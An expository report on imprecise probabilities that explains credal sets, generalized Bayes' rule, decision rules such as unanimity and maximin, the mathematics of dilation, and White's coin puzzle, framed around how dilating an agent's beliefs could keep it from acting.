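# Dilation of imprecise probabilities and how it can be used to stop an agent from acting

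## Sets of probabilities, and how an agent decides with them

The theory of imprecise probability describes an agent's beliefs by a set of probability measures instead of a single one. An experiment dilates the agent's belief about an event if every possible result would widen the range of probabilities that the measures give the event. Philosophers and statisticians have mostly treated dilation as a puzzle about rational belief, but it can also affect what an agent does. Some agents act only if every measure in the set favours acting, and a person who controls what such an agent learns may be able to stop it from acting by dilating its beliefs. Whether this works depends on how the agent updates its set and what rule it uses to choose with that set.

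### Reasons for holding a set

On the standard Bayesian view, a rational agent has an exact probability for every proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates a difficulty with this view, using the probability that global mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. Someone who says it is 0.75 will struggle to explain why it is not 0.7497. The alternative is to keep every probability measure that fits the evidence. These measures form the agent's credal set, M, which we can picture as a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion.

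The most common reason for using a set of probabilities is scarce data. Suppose one coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses and another has never been tossed. A Bayesian who appeals to symmetry gives heads a probability of one half for both coins, though the evidence is very different. With sets, the first coin gets the single value 0.5 and the second gets the whole range from 0 to 1. Single probabilities can still reflect the difference, as their defenders point out, because one more toss would barely change the first number but might change the second a lot. However, this gives the agent no reason to prefer a bet on the tested coin, as many people do.

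Disagreement among experts is another reason to use sets of probabilities. Averaging the experts' opinions can lose a judgment they all share. Suppose one expert gives X and Y a probability of 1/3 each, another gives them 2/3 each, and both regard X and Y as independent. The averaged measure gives each proposition 1/2 and their conjunction 5/18, but independence would require 1/4. A set containing both experts' measures preserves their agreement about independence and their disagreement about the probabilities.

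A set of probabilities can also serve as a robustness check. If a small change in a probability that the agent more or less made up changes which option is recommended, the recommendation deserves little trust. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) gives an example with a coin whose probability of heads is between 28% and 70%. Three options are each best in some part of that range.

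The lower probability of an event A is the smallest probability that any measure in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest:

L(A) = min of p(A) over all p in M

U(A) = max of p(A) over all p in M

The two are linked by U(A) = 1 − L(not A). An urn example that Daniel Ellsberg made famous shows how they behave. The urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Red has lower and upper probability 1/3, while blue and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3. Lower probabilities do not add up as ordinary ones do, because blue and yellow each have lower probability 0 but "blue or yellow" has probability 2/3 under every measure. The separate ranges also don't show that any measure that gives blue a high probability gives yellow a low one. The set of measures contains more information than any list of ranges, and some of the argument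 about dilation depends on this difference.

An option f yields some utility in each state of the world. Its expected utility under the measure p, written Eₚ(f), is the sum over all states of the utility in each state times the probability of that state. As with events, the lower expected utility L(f) is the smallest value of Eₚ(f) over the credal set, and the upper expected utility U(f) is the largest.

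### Learning by generalized Bayes' rule

When an agent with one probability measure learns E, it conditions on E. An agent with a credal set can do this with every measure at once:

p(A | E) = p(A and E) / p(E), for every p in M with p(E) > 0

The conditioned measures form the new credal set. This is generalized Bayes' rule, and economists call it full Bayesian or prior-by-prior updating.

Usually it does what one would hope. Suppose a mechanic puts the probability that a part is faulty somewhere between 1/3 and 2/3. A test flags 80% of faulty parts and 20% of sound ones, and every measure in the mechanic's set agrees on those two rates. The test flags the part. The measure that started at 1/3 moves to

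(0.8 × 1/3) / (0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 2/3) = 2/3

and the measure that started at 2/3 moves, by the same sum, to 8/9. The range has gone up, as it should, and its width has shrunk from 1/3 to 2/9. Had the test passed the part, the new range would have run from 1/9 to 1/3, which is also 2/9 wide. A second, independent flag would take the mechanic from the range 2/3 to 8/9 to one between 8/9 and 32/33.

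A surprising result can widen a range even in this well-behaved setting. A mechanic who starts between 0.8 and 0.9 and then sees the part pass ends up between 0.50 and 0.69. If the part had been flagged instead, the range would have narrowed to between 0.94 and 0.97, so whether the range widens depends on the result. Dilation is stranger, because every possible result widens the range.

If the mechanic starts with the full range from 0 to 1, no number of imperfect tests will narrow it, because the measure at 0 stays at 0, the measure at 1 stays at 1, and the others still fill the space between. The statistician Peter Walley accepted this as a fair consequence of claiming complete ignorance, and noted that sets close to complete ignorance can still give reasonable results.

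Generalized Bayes' rule is the least committal of the competing update rules. A lemma in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) shows that the ranges produced by two of the others, Dempster's rule and the geometric rule, always lie inside the range produced by generalized Bayes' rule.

### Six decision rules

An agent with a single probability measure picks the option with the highest expected utility. If the agent has a set of measures, that option may differ from one measure to another, and theorists have proposed several ways to choose in that case.

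- The unanimity rule keeps the status quo s unless another option is better under every measure. Leave s for f only if Eₚ(f) > Eₚ(s) for all p in M.
- Maximin expected utility ranks options by their worst case over the set. Choose the f with the highest L(f).
- Maximality permits any option that no single rival beats under every measure. Permit f if there is no g with Eₚ(g) > Eₚ(f) for all p in M.
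- E-admissibility permits any option that is best under at least one measure. Permit f if some p in M has Eₚ(f) ≥ Eₚ(g) for all g.
- The Hurwicz rule mixes worst and best case with a fixed weight α between 0 and 1. Choose the f with the highest αL(f) + (1 − α)U(f).
- Minimax regret looks at how far an option could fall short of the best available one. Choose the f with the smallest value of R(f), where R(f) is the maximum over p in M of (max over g of Eₚ(g)) − Eₚ(f).

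*Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) states maximin, maximality and E-admissibility in essentially this form. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* derives maximin from axioms on preferences, including a preference for hedging against uncertainty. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, points out that all three rules reduce to ordinary expected utility when the set contains only one measure. The rules can recommend different choices only when the measures in the set disagree.

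The coin with a probability of heads between 28% and 70% shows how far apart they can come. Troffaes offers the agent six options:

| Option | Pays if heads | Pays if tails | Lower expected utility | Upper expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 |

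Maximin picks option 5, the sure thing. Maximality permits 1, 2, 3 and 5. It excludes 4 because option 5 beats it under every measure, and 6 because option 1 does. E-admissibility permits only 1, 2 and 3. It excludes option 5 because no probability of heads makes that the best choice, and there is a good argument for excluding it. An agent who picks option 2 with probability 20% and option 3 with probability 80% can expect 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, which is more than the 2.35 from option 5. On the same payoffs, the Hurwicz rule with α = 1/2 chooses option 3, and minimax regret chooses option 5. An agent that follows the unanimity rule and starts with option 4 will move to option 5 and then refuse every further offer.

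Maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are only two options, so an agent choosing only between acting and not acting can use either rule.

### Bewley's reason for staying put

Unlike the other five rules, the unanimity rule needs a status quo. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, arrived at the rule by dropping the assumption that an agent can rank any two options. This leaves a partial ranking, in which f ranks above g only if it has the higher expected utility under every measure in a set. After the agent learns something, the same test applies with each measure conditioned on what the agent learned, so the theory includes generalized Bayes' rule.

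A partial ranking leaves many pairs of options incomparable, which is different from being tied. An agent that is indifferent between two options will switch for a small bonus, but if its measures rank them differently, it may well turn the bonus down because the other option is still better under some of the measures. Bewley handles such cases with an inertia assumption, under which the agent stays with what it was already doing or planning to do unless an alternative is better under every measure.

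Bewley's main reason for inertia is that choice among incomparable options would otherwise be arbitrary, and arbitrary choice can cost money. An agent that chooses arbitrarily might pay a little to swap A for B, then B for C, then C for A, and end up with A again and less money. Inertia prevents this when the offers are unexpected, because each swap must then be an improvement under every probability measure, and a series of such improvements can't lead back to A. Bewley adds that inertia simplifies life by making changes of plan rarer. Inertia also fits the observation that people who disagree seldom bet with each other. Two of his agents will bet on an event only if the lowest probability that one gives it is higher than the highest probability that the other gives it.

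He treats inertia as an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality but does not follow from it. An agent can therefore drop inertia and keep the credal set. The rule's advice also depends on what counts as the status quo, which is not always obvious.

In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) treat the unanimity ranking as the set of preferences an agent could prove to others, and ask how the agent should choose when it has no such proof. Their Caution axiom requires the agent to take a sure option over an uncertain one unless it has a conclusive case for the uncertain one. Together with some milder conditions, this axiom turns the unanimity ranking into maximin over the same credal set. Gilboa and colleagues concede that the axiom is demanding, and that many people find it unreasonable to judge an option by its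 worst case alone.

### A running example, and what counts as paralysis

One small decision problem is enough for most of what follows. An agent can act or do nothing. Acting pays +2 if a proposition H is true and −1 if H is false. Doing nothing pays 0 and is the status quo. If p is the probability of H, acting is worth

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

which is positive when p is above 1/3. The agent's measures may disagree about all sorts of other things, but they agree that P(H) = 1/2. Acting is therefore worth 0.5 under every one of them. All six rules recommend it, and the agent acts.

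Doing nothing has a fixed utility of 0, so the unanimity rule and maximin give the same decision in this problem, except in an exact tie. Under both rules, the agent acts when the lower expected utility of acting is above zero.

In this report, paralysis means that an agent stays with the status quo after receiving a message, although it would have acted without the message. Some philosophers use the word more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jon Williamson's objection that, when a coin's bias is unknown, an agent with a wide set of probabilities cannot compare a bet on heads with a bet on tails, and so cannot decide between them. The encyclopedia answers that sets were meant to represent exactly this kind of incomparability. That dispute is about agents who were undecided from the start, not agents who would have acted if they hadn't received a message.

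Sometimes the agent is right to change its mind. Suppose a reliable test comes back negative and lowers the probability of H to 1/5 under every measure. The expected value of acting is then −0.4, so an agent with a single probability would also decline, and declining is justified caution. The troubling case is one where, after the message, the probability of H is below 1/3 under some measures but still well above it under others, and the agent stops without clear evidence against H. A message can also both lower the probabilities and spread them out, and then there is no sharp line between caution and paralysis.

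If some measures assign a probability above 1/3 and others assign one below it, maximality and E-admissibility permit the agent either to act or to do nothing. Neither rule requires it to do nothing.

A rule that permits an agent to refuse a bet can still let it miss a sure gain when decisions come in sequence. The philosopher Adam Elga raised this problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of his example with two bets on a coin of unknown bias. Bet A loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and bet B does the reverse. Each bet alone has an expected value anywhere from −10 to 15, so an agent may refuse the first and then refuse the second for the same reason. Taking both would have paid 5 for certain. Elga concluded that rational agents should have precise probabilities. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele replied that a rule can legitimately permit both refusals, since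 it leaves the agent equally free to accept.

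## How learning can widen a set of probabilities

The mechanic's measures agreed about how the test result depended on a fault and disagreed only about how likely a fault was. Dilation arises in the opposite case, when the measures agree or nearly agree on an event's probability but disagree about how the event depends on what the agent is about to observe.

### Two tosses of a fair coin

Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) contains the standard example of dilation. Someone will toss a fair coin twice. The agent is certain that each toss has a 1/2 probability of landing heads, but knows nothing about how the tosses relate to each other. The second toss might copy the first, reverse it, or be independent of it. The credal set therefore contains every measure that gives heads a probability of 1/2 on each toss.

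Caprio and Seidenfeld (2023), in *Constriction for sets of probabilities*, index these measures by a single number, the probability that both tosses land heads. Call it r. It can lie anywhere from 0 to 1/2, and it fixes everything else:

| | Second toss heads | Second toss tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss heads | r | 1/2 − r |
| First toss tails | 1/2 − r | r |

Adding up the first column gives 1/2 whatever r is, so before the first toss the agent has an exact probability for heads on the second. Conditioning on the first toss gives

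P(second heads | first heads) = r / (1/2) = 2r

P(second heads | first tails) = (1/2 − r) / (1/2) = 1 − 2r

and these values do depend on r:

| r | How the tosses relate | Before the first toss | After heads | After tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | They always differ | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/8 | They usually differ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 1/4 | They are independent | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3/8 | They usually match | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
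| 1/2 | They always match | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

Whichever way the first coin lands, the probability of heads on the second toss widens from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. The agent can predict this before the first toss.

Each measure follows the law of total probability, so its prior value is the average of its two possible later values. If that value falls after heads, it must rise after tails. The set's range can widen after either result because different measures give the highest and lowest values each time. After heads, the lowest value comes from the measure on which the tosses always differ, and after tails it comes from the measure on which they always match.

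The agent was ignorant about the link from the start, since the probability of two heads already ranged from 0 to 1/2. The statistician Constantinos Goutis made this point in a comment published with Wasserman and Seidenfeld's *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (1994), which described dilation as revealing hidden uncertainty. Whether this makes dilation reasonable is disputed.

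If the agent knows a little about the link between the tosses, the range widens less. If r lies between 0.2 and 0.3, the probability of heads on the second toss ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 after either result. If r lies between 0.3 and 0.5, the agent knows the tosses tend to match, and the range is 0.6 to 1 after heads and 0 to 0.4 after tails. Both ranges are wider than the agent's initial probability of exactly 1/2, but neither contains 1/2, so the agent has also learned something about which way the second toss will go.

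### The definition, and why there is no reverse effect

Write L(A | B) and U(A | B) for the smallest and largest values of p(A | B) over the credal set. An observation has several possible results, exactly one of which will occur. It dilates A if, for every possible result B,

L(A | B) ≤ L(A) and U(A | B) ≥ U(A)

with at least one of the two inequalities strict for each B. If both are strict for every B, the observation strictly dilates A. Walley's example is a case of strict dilation. The definition requires the new range to contain the old one, which is more than being wider.

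Caprio and Seidenfeld prove that no experiment with finitely many possible results can do the opposite and put the new range strictly inside the old one every time. If every result raised the lower probability of A, a measure that started at the bottom of the range, or close enough to it, would have to give A a higher probability after every result, which the law of total probability again rules out. The mechanic's range did become narrower after either test result, but only by moving up or down, out of the old range.

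Experiments with infinitely many results can be an exception. Caprio and Seidenfeld construct one in which A's starting probabilities are all the values strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, and each result leaves A with a single value in that interval. The construction fails if the starting set includes its endpoints.

Dilation first attracted attention as a problem for a well-known theorem. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good argued that an agent with a single probability measure should always welcome free information before making a final decision. Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld pointed out to him that an agent with a set of measures can expect new information to make it less certain, and Good replied in a 1974 note, *A Little Learning Can Be Dangerous*.

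### What the credal set must contain

The general theory began with Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*. Their results use a simple measure of dependence:

d(p) = p(A and B) − p(A) · p(B)

Learning B raises the probability of A under p if d(p) is positive and lowers it if d(p) is negative. If d(p) is zero, A and B are independent under p. The sign of d can differ between measures in the same credal set.

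Their Theorem 2.1 gives a necessary condition. Suppose the credal set M is closed and convex, which means that it includes its own boundary and every mixture of its members, and suppose every measure in it gives B a probability strictly between 0 and 1. If learning whether B is true dilates A, then

d(p) = 0 for some p in M

The proof takes a few lines. Let p be a measure that gives A its lowest probability after B, and let q be one that gives A its highest. Dilation means that

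p(A | B) = L(A | B) ≤ L(A) ≤ p(A)

so d(p) is negative or zero. The same reasoning at the other end shows that d(q) is positive or zero. Now mix the two measures, moving the weight gradually from p to q. Every mixture belongs to M, and d changes continuously along the way, so at some point it must equal zero.

This kind of dilation therefore can't happen when an agent knows the direction of a dependence. If smoke makes a fire more likely under every measure in the agent's set, learning whether there is smoke can't dilate the probability of a fire.

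The theorem requires the set of measures to be convex. If Walley's example includes only the measures with r = 0.1 and r = 0.4, the probability of heads on the second toss still goes from 1/2 to the range 0.2 to 0.8 after either result of the first toss, although neither measure makes the tosses independent. The even mixture of the two, with r = 0.25, does make them independent, but it is no longer in the set.

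Theorem 2.3 gives a sufficient condition. An observation strictly dilates A if, for every possible result B,

some p in M has p(A) = L(A) and d(p) < 0

some q in M has q(A) = U(A) and d(q) > 0

The first measure starts at the bottom of the range and falls when the agent learns B, so L(A | B) must be below L(A). The second starts at the top and rises, so U(A | B) must be above U(A). If learning B lowers the probability of A under some measure, learning that B is false raises it. For the argument to apply to both results, each end of the starting range therefore needs one measure under which A and B are positively correlated and another under which they are negatively correlated. In Walley's example, every measure in the set gives A a starting probability of 1/2, so the two ends coincide.

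A small calculation shows that there is a gap between the two conditions. Let B have probability 1/2, and let the credal set consist of the measures p and q and all their mixtures. A has probability 0.4 under p and 0.6 under q. The dependence is d(p) = −g under p and d(q) = g under q, with g > 0.

| g | Range before | Range if B is true | Range if B is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 | exactly 0.5 |
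| 0.15 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.7 |

In both sets, the even mixture makes A and B independent, but only the second set dilates, so the condition in Theorem 2.1 is not sufficient for dilation. The condition in Theorem 2.3 is not necessary, because the second set dilates without meeting it. The second set fails that condition because only p attains the lower bound of 0.4, and p's dependence has the wrong sign when B is false.

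For sets of this kind, Wasserman and Seidenfeld work out exactly where dilation begins. It occurs when

g / (q(A) − p(A)) > the larger of p(not B) and q(not B)

which in the example means that g must exceed 0.1. Uncertainty about the dependence has to be large compared with uncertainty about A itself. An exact condition for credal sets in general has been harder to get right, and Nielsen and Stewart (2021) give counterexamples to some that other theorists had proposed.

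### Small departures from a single measure

Complete ignorance about a link may seem an extreme assumption, so it matters whether dilation also affects agents who are nearly sure of their probabilities. Statisticians often model such agents by starting with one measure P₀ and adding every measure close to it. The simplest version is the contamination neighbourhood. It contains every measure of the form

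(1 − ε) · P₀ + ε · Q

where ε is a small fixed number and Q is any measure whatever. The agent trusts P₀ except for a fraction ε of the probability, which could be anywhere.

Suppose A and B each have probability 1/2 under P₀ and are independent, and let ε be 0.1. The lower probability of A is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the upper probability is 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55. Now the agent learns B. For the lower end, put all the contamination on "B and not A":

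L(A | B) = (0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.225 / 0.55 ≈ 0.41

For the upper end, put it all on "A and B":

U(A | B) = (0.225 + 0.1) / 0.55 ≈ 0.59

If the agent learns instead that B is false, the range also widens from 0.45–0.55 to 0.41–0.59, an increase in width from 0.10 to 0.18. The contamination accounts for a tenth of the total probability at first, but it can account for a larger share of what remains once the agent has discarded half the possibilities.

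Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1997), in *Divisive Conditioning*, found when contamination neighbourhoods dilate, and Pelessoni and Vicig (2021), in *Dilation properties of coherent Nearly-Linear models*, derive the same condition from a more general theorem. If every combination of A or not-A with a result has positive probability under P₀, an observation strictly dilates A exactly when, for every result B,

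−ε · P₀(not A) · P₀(not B) < P₀(A and B) − P₀(A) · P₀(B) < ε · P₀(A) · P₀(not B)

Dilation requires A and B to be close to independent under P₀, and a larger ε allows a larger departure from independence. In the example, dilation occurs as long as P₀(A | B) is between 0.45 and 0.55.

Evidence that bears strongly on A moves the range as well as widening it. If P₀(A | B) is 0.8 and P₀(A | not B) is 0.2, the range becomes 0.65–0.84 when B is true and 0.16–0.35 when it is false. Each range is still 0.18 wide, but neither overlaps the old one, so there is no dilation. Pelessoni and Vicig show that, under mild conditions, conditioning widens the range in a contamination model after every possible result, whether or not the evidence is informative. Only when the evidence is uninformative does the new range contain all of the old one.

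For any continuous distribution P₀ on the real line, there are two events that are exactly independent under it. Wasserman and Seidenfeld conclude that every contamination neighbourhood of such a distribution dilates some event, however small ε is.

### The one neighbourhood that never dilates

Some sets of probabilities never dilate. The clearest example is a density-ratio neighbourhood of the uniform measure on the interval from 0 to 1. A density describes how thickly a measure spreads its probability over the interval, and the uniform measure's density is constant. The neighbourhood contains every measure whose density is nowhere more than k times as high as it is anywhere else, for some fixed k above 1.

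Write u(A) for the uniform probability of A. To make A as improbable as possible, give it the lowest density allowed and give everything outside it k times as much. To make A as probable as possible, do the reverse:

L(A) = u(A) / (u(A) + k · u(not A))

U(A) = k · u(A) / (k · u(A) + u(not A))

When the agent learns B, it discards everything outside B. The limit on the density ratio still holds inside B, and any density on B that satisfies the limit extends to a density on the whole interval that also satisfies it. The same two formulas therefore give the new range, with u(A | B) in place of u(A).

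Both formulas increase with the uniform probability u. L(A | B) can be no higher than L(A) only if u(A | B) is no higher than u(A), and U(A | B) can be no lower than U(A) only if u(A | B) is no lower than u(A). Dilation requires both, so u(A | B) must equal u(A), and then the range does not change.

Contamination neighbourhoods behave differently from density-ratio neighbourhoods because they allow a fixed amount of probability to be placed anywhere, and that amount matters more in a small region than in a large one. A density-ratio neighbourhood limits how much more probable one part of the space can be than another, and that limit is equally strict in every region.

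Seidenfeld and Wasserman also prove the converse for neighbourhoods of the uniform measure that treat all parts of the interval alike, so that rearranging a density never takes it out of the set. All the neighbourhoods in common use meet this condition. Apart from the uniform measure on its own, the only ones that never dilate any event are the density-ratio neighbourhoods, so making any other kind smaller does not prevent dilation.

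### Adding coins to the model

This immunity is easily lost. By Theorem 2.4 of the 1993 paper, if some event E has an imprecise probability, with 0 < L(E) < U(E) < 1, and we can add two coins to the model, then some event in the enlarged model undergoes dilation. One coin is fair, and the other has a known bias that we may choose. The coins are independent of E and of each other under every measure.

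One can prove it by building the event. Suppose first that the range of E includes 1/2 in its interior, for example 0.45 to 0.55. Let F be the event that the fair coin lands heads and E is true, or the coin lands tails and E is false. Under every measure,

p(F) = 1/2 · p(E) + 1/2 · (1 − p(E)) = 1/2

so F starts with an exact probability. Once the agent sees heads, F is true just in case E is, and its range becomes 0.45 to 0.55. Once the agent sees tails, F is true just in case E is false, and the range is again 0.45 to 0.55.

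The biased coin extends the construction to events whose probability range excludes 1/2. Suppose the probability of E ranges from 0.6 to 0.8, and the biased coin has a 0.7 probability of heads. Let G be the event that E is true and this coin lands heads. The probability of G ranges from 0.42 to 0.56, which includes 1/2, so the same construction works with G in place of E. The probability of the new event F then goes from exactly 1/2 to 0.42–0.56 if the fair coin lands heads, and to 0.44–0.58 if it lands tails. If the range for E lies below 1/2, the construction uses "not E" instead.

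A density-ratio neighbourhood gives some events imprecise probabilities, so it loses its immunity to dilation once the model includes fair coins. Wasserman and Seidenfeld conclude more generally that no model can combine fair coins, immunity to dilation and imprecise probabilities.

The theorem does not establish how much the agent should care about the event that dilates. The fair coin is independent of E, so seeing it land does not change the range of probabilities for E. The event that dilates combines E with the coin's result, and the agent may have no reason to bet on it. Wasserman and Seidenfeld say they have no measure of how often dilation affects events of interest, and they advise statisticians neither to worry about it for now nor to dismiss it. They cite cases from practice, including one in an expert system and one in statistical prediction with an exponential distribution. Their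 advice not to worry also depends on where the observations come from, because a person who chooses what the agent observes can look for an observation that dilates the event the agent cares about.

### How far a range can widen

Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman defined the extent of dilation as the smallest increase in width over all possible results, so the agent is certain to face at least that increase. They calculated it for two kinds of neighbourhood. They were interested in the short run, and contrasted dilation with theorems on how different people's opinions merge as evidence accumulates. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, treat that contrast as open to question.

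Pelessoni and Vicig extend the calculation to a larger family, the nearly-linear models, which take their name from the way they stretch and shift a single measure P₀. In the main branch of the family, any event that is neither certain nor impossible has

L(A) = max(b · P₀(A) + a, 0)

U(A) = min(b · P₀(A) + 1 − a − b, 1)

with a no greater than 0, b greater than 0, and a + b between 0 and 1. Setting a = 0 and b = 1 − ε gives the contamination neighbourhood. Setting b = 1 gives the total variation neighbourhood, which contains every measure that differs from P₀ by at most a fixed amount on any event. Setting b = 1 + δ and a = −δ gives the pari-mutuel model. Leaving aside cases where a lower probability drops to zero, which favour dilation, they find that dilation occurs in all of these models when

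L(A) ≤ P₀(A | not B) ≤ U(A) for every result B

This always holds if A is independent of the observation under P₀.

The following table uses the formulas to compare models that start from the same range. A has probability 1/2 under the central measure and is independent of an observation with either two or ten equally likely results.

| Neighbourhood | Range before | After one of two results | After one of ten results |
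|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination, ε = 0.1 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.41 to 0.59 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| Total variation, distance 0.05 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0 to 1 |
| Pari-mutuel, δ = 0.1 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.39 to 0.61 | 0 to 1 |
| Density ratio, k = 11/9 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

A more detailed observation does more damage in the first three models. With contamination, the width after a result B is

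ε / ((1 − ε) · P₀(B) + ε)

which approaches 1 as B becomes less probable. The most probable result therefore produces the smallest increase, and determines the extent of dilation. With total variation, the combination of A with one of the ten results has a central probability of only 0.05, and the model allows 0.05 to move elsewhere, so A may have no probability left once the agent has learned that result.

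Making an observation more detailed can also prevent dilation. If one possible result would prove or refute A, that result gives A a probability of 1 or 0 under every measure, so the new range can't contain the old one unless A was already certain or impossible. Pelessoni and Vicig note that when the model has only six basic states, any observation with more than three possible results must have at least one that identifies the state exactly, so it can't cause dilation. The other results may still widen the range considerably.

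Merging results doesn't reliably prevent dilation either. Pelessoni and Vicig give an example in which A starts at 0.41–0.71 and the observation has three possible results. Their formulas give ranges of 0.09–1, 0–1 and 0.17–0.83 for these results, so the agent's range widens by at least 0.37 whichever one occurs. If the agent learns only whether the third result occurred, a single range of 0.29–0.96 replaces the first two, and it still contains the original range. For contamination models with finitely many results and no extreme probabilities, Herron and colleagues proved that whenever an observation with three or more results dilates an event, some coarser version of the observation also dilates it. Pelessoni and Vicig extend this to much of their larger family.

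Ordinary statistical data tend to cause less dilation, because the measures usually agree on how probable the data are under each hypothesis. Wasserman and Seidenfeld consider an agent learning about the bias of a coin. The possible biases are divided into ten equal intervals, and the agent gives each interval a probability of exactly 0.1 but has no view about how the probability is spread within it. By their criterion, one toss dilates only the two middle intervals. The probability that the bias lies between 0.4 and 0.5 widens from 0.10 to the range 0.07–0.11 if the coin lands heads, and to 0.09–0.13 if it lands tails. With more and narrower intervals, the part of the scale that dilates shrinks towards zero.

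The same agent is much more vulnerable to dilation when it learns a fact that cuts across the intervals, such as whether the second decimal digit of the bias is even. Its probability measures differ completely in how they divide the probability within each interval between even and odd digits. The probability that the bias lies between 0.4 and 0.5 therefore widens from exactly 0.10 to the whole range from 0 to 1, whether the digit is even or odd.

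## Is the widening a mistake?

An agent should resist dilation if it is an error of reasoning, perhaps by treating some messages as irrelevant. If dilation is the right response to the evidence, the agent has to accept the wider range, and any remedy must change how it makes decisions. Philosophers have argued about this mostly through one example, from Roger White's *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010).

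### White's coin puzzle

Brett Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* (2012), tells the story with two characters, Jack and Mark. Jack has a coin that Mark knows is fair. Jack knows whether some proposition E is true, but Mark has no idea. Jack paints over the coin so that Mark can't tell heads from tails, then writes "E" on one side and "not E" on the other. He tells Mark that the true statement is on the heads side. He then tosses the coin, and Mark sees it land with "E" facing up.

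Let H be the proposition that the coin landed heads. If E is true, the "E" side is heads, so H is true. If E is false, the "E" side is tails, so H is false. Mark has therefore learned that H and E have the same truth value.

Now take any one measure in Mark's credal set, and write h for P(H) and p for P(E). The toss has nothing to do with whether E is true, so the two are independent under this measure. They can match in two ways:

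P(H and E) = hp

P(not H and not E) = (1 − h)(1 − p)

The coin landed heads only in the first case, so

P(H | H and E match) = hp / (hp + (1 − h)(1 − p))

For a fair coin, h is 1/2 and the right-hand side reduces to p, so every measure now gives H the probability it gave E. If the coin had landed with "not E" facing up, the same steps would have led to 1 − p. Since Mark's probability for E ranges from 0 to 1, his probability for H widens from exactly 1/2 to that same range, whichever side comes up.

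This can happen even if Mark is not completely ignorant about E. If his range for E is 0.3 to 0.6, his range for H becomes 0.3–0.6 or 0.4–0.7, depending on the result. The coin doesn't have to be fair either. If it lands heads 90% of the time and his range for E is 0.4 to 0.6, the probability of H widens from 0.9 to 0.86–0.93 after either result.

This example reverses the one in the previous section, where seeing the coin dilated the probability that the coin and E match. Here, learning whether they match dilates the probability that the coin landed heads.

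White thinks it is absurd for Mark to give up his confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of heads, and he concludes that imprecise probabilities are irrational. He prefers the principle of indifference, which assigns E a probability of 1/2 when there is no evidence either way. The formula then leaves H at 1/2.

### Is the message irrelevant?

The widening is puzzling in large part because the message seems to have no bearing on the toss. Mark knows nothing about E, so it is hard to see how a match with E could tell him anything about H.

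For an agent with a single measure, though, the message is irrelevant only if p is exactly 1/2. Suppose Mark is 90% confident of E. He knows that the true statement is on the heads side, so when "E" lands facing up he should be 90% confident of heads. The coin's fairness doesn't override this, because agents should match their probabilities to a known chance only when they have no more direct evidence about the outcome, and the visible side of the coin is direct evidence for anyone with an opinion about E. The message strongly favours heads on some measures in Mark's actual set and tails on others.

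Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum, in *Intuitive Dilation?* (2015), question whether intuition is a good guide here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that learning an "if and only if" statement has counterintuitive effects even when every probability is precise. In one of Topey's examples, Mark thinks it 30% likely that Amanda came to his party and 70% likely that Becky did. If their decisions were independent and he learns that either both came or neither did, both probabilities move to 50%, although he has heard nothing about either woman in particular. People who find this surprising shouldn't put much weight on their surprise at White's coin. The explanation doesn't obviously cover Walley's two tosses, where the agent learns only that the first coin landed heads, and the encyclopedia leaves open whether it covers every case of dilation.

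Walley regarded dilation as surprising but reasonable. Ignorance about how two tosses are linked matters to a bet on the second only after the agent has seen the first.

Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation* (2014), agree with Walley about that case and argue that the more shocking examples depend on a confusion about independence. In their version of White's puzzle, E is the event that a second coin of unknown bias β lands heads, and someone announces whether the two coins match. The coins are independent of each other under every measure, but the agent learns only whether they match. The probability of H given a match is β, so the first coin is independent of the announcement only if β is 1/2. A message can't dilate an event that is independent of it under every measure, and this example doesn't meet that condition. James Joyce, a philosopher who defends imprecise probabilities,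 similarly argues that an agent may be unable to tell whether a message makes an event more or less likely because the two are independent, or because the agent doesn't know how they interact. Only independence justifies ignoring the message.

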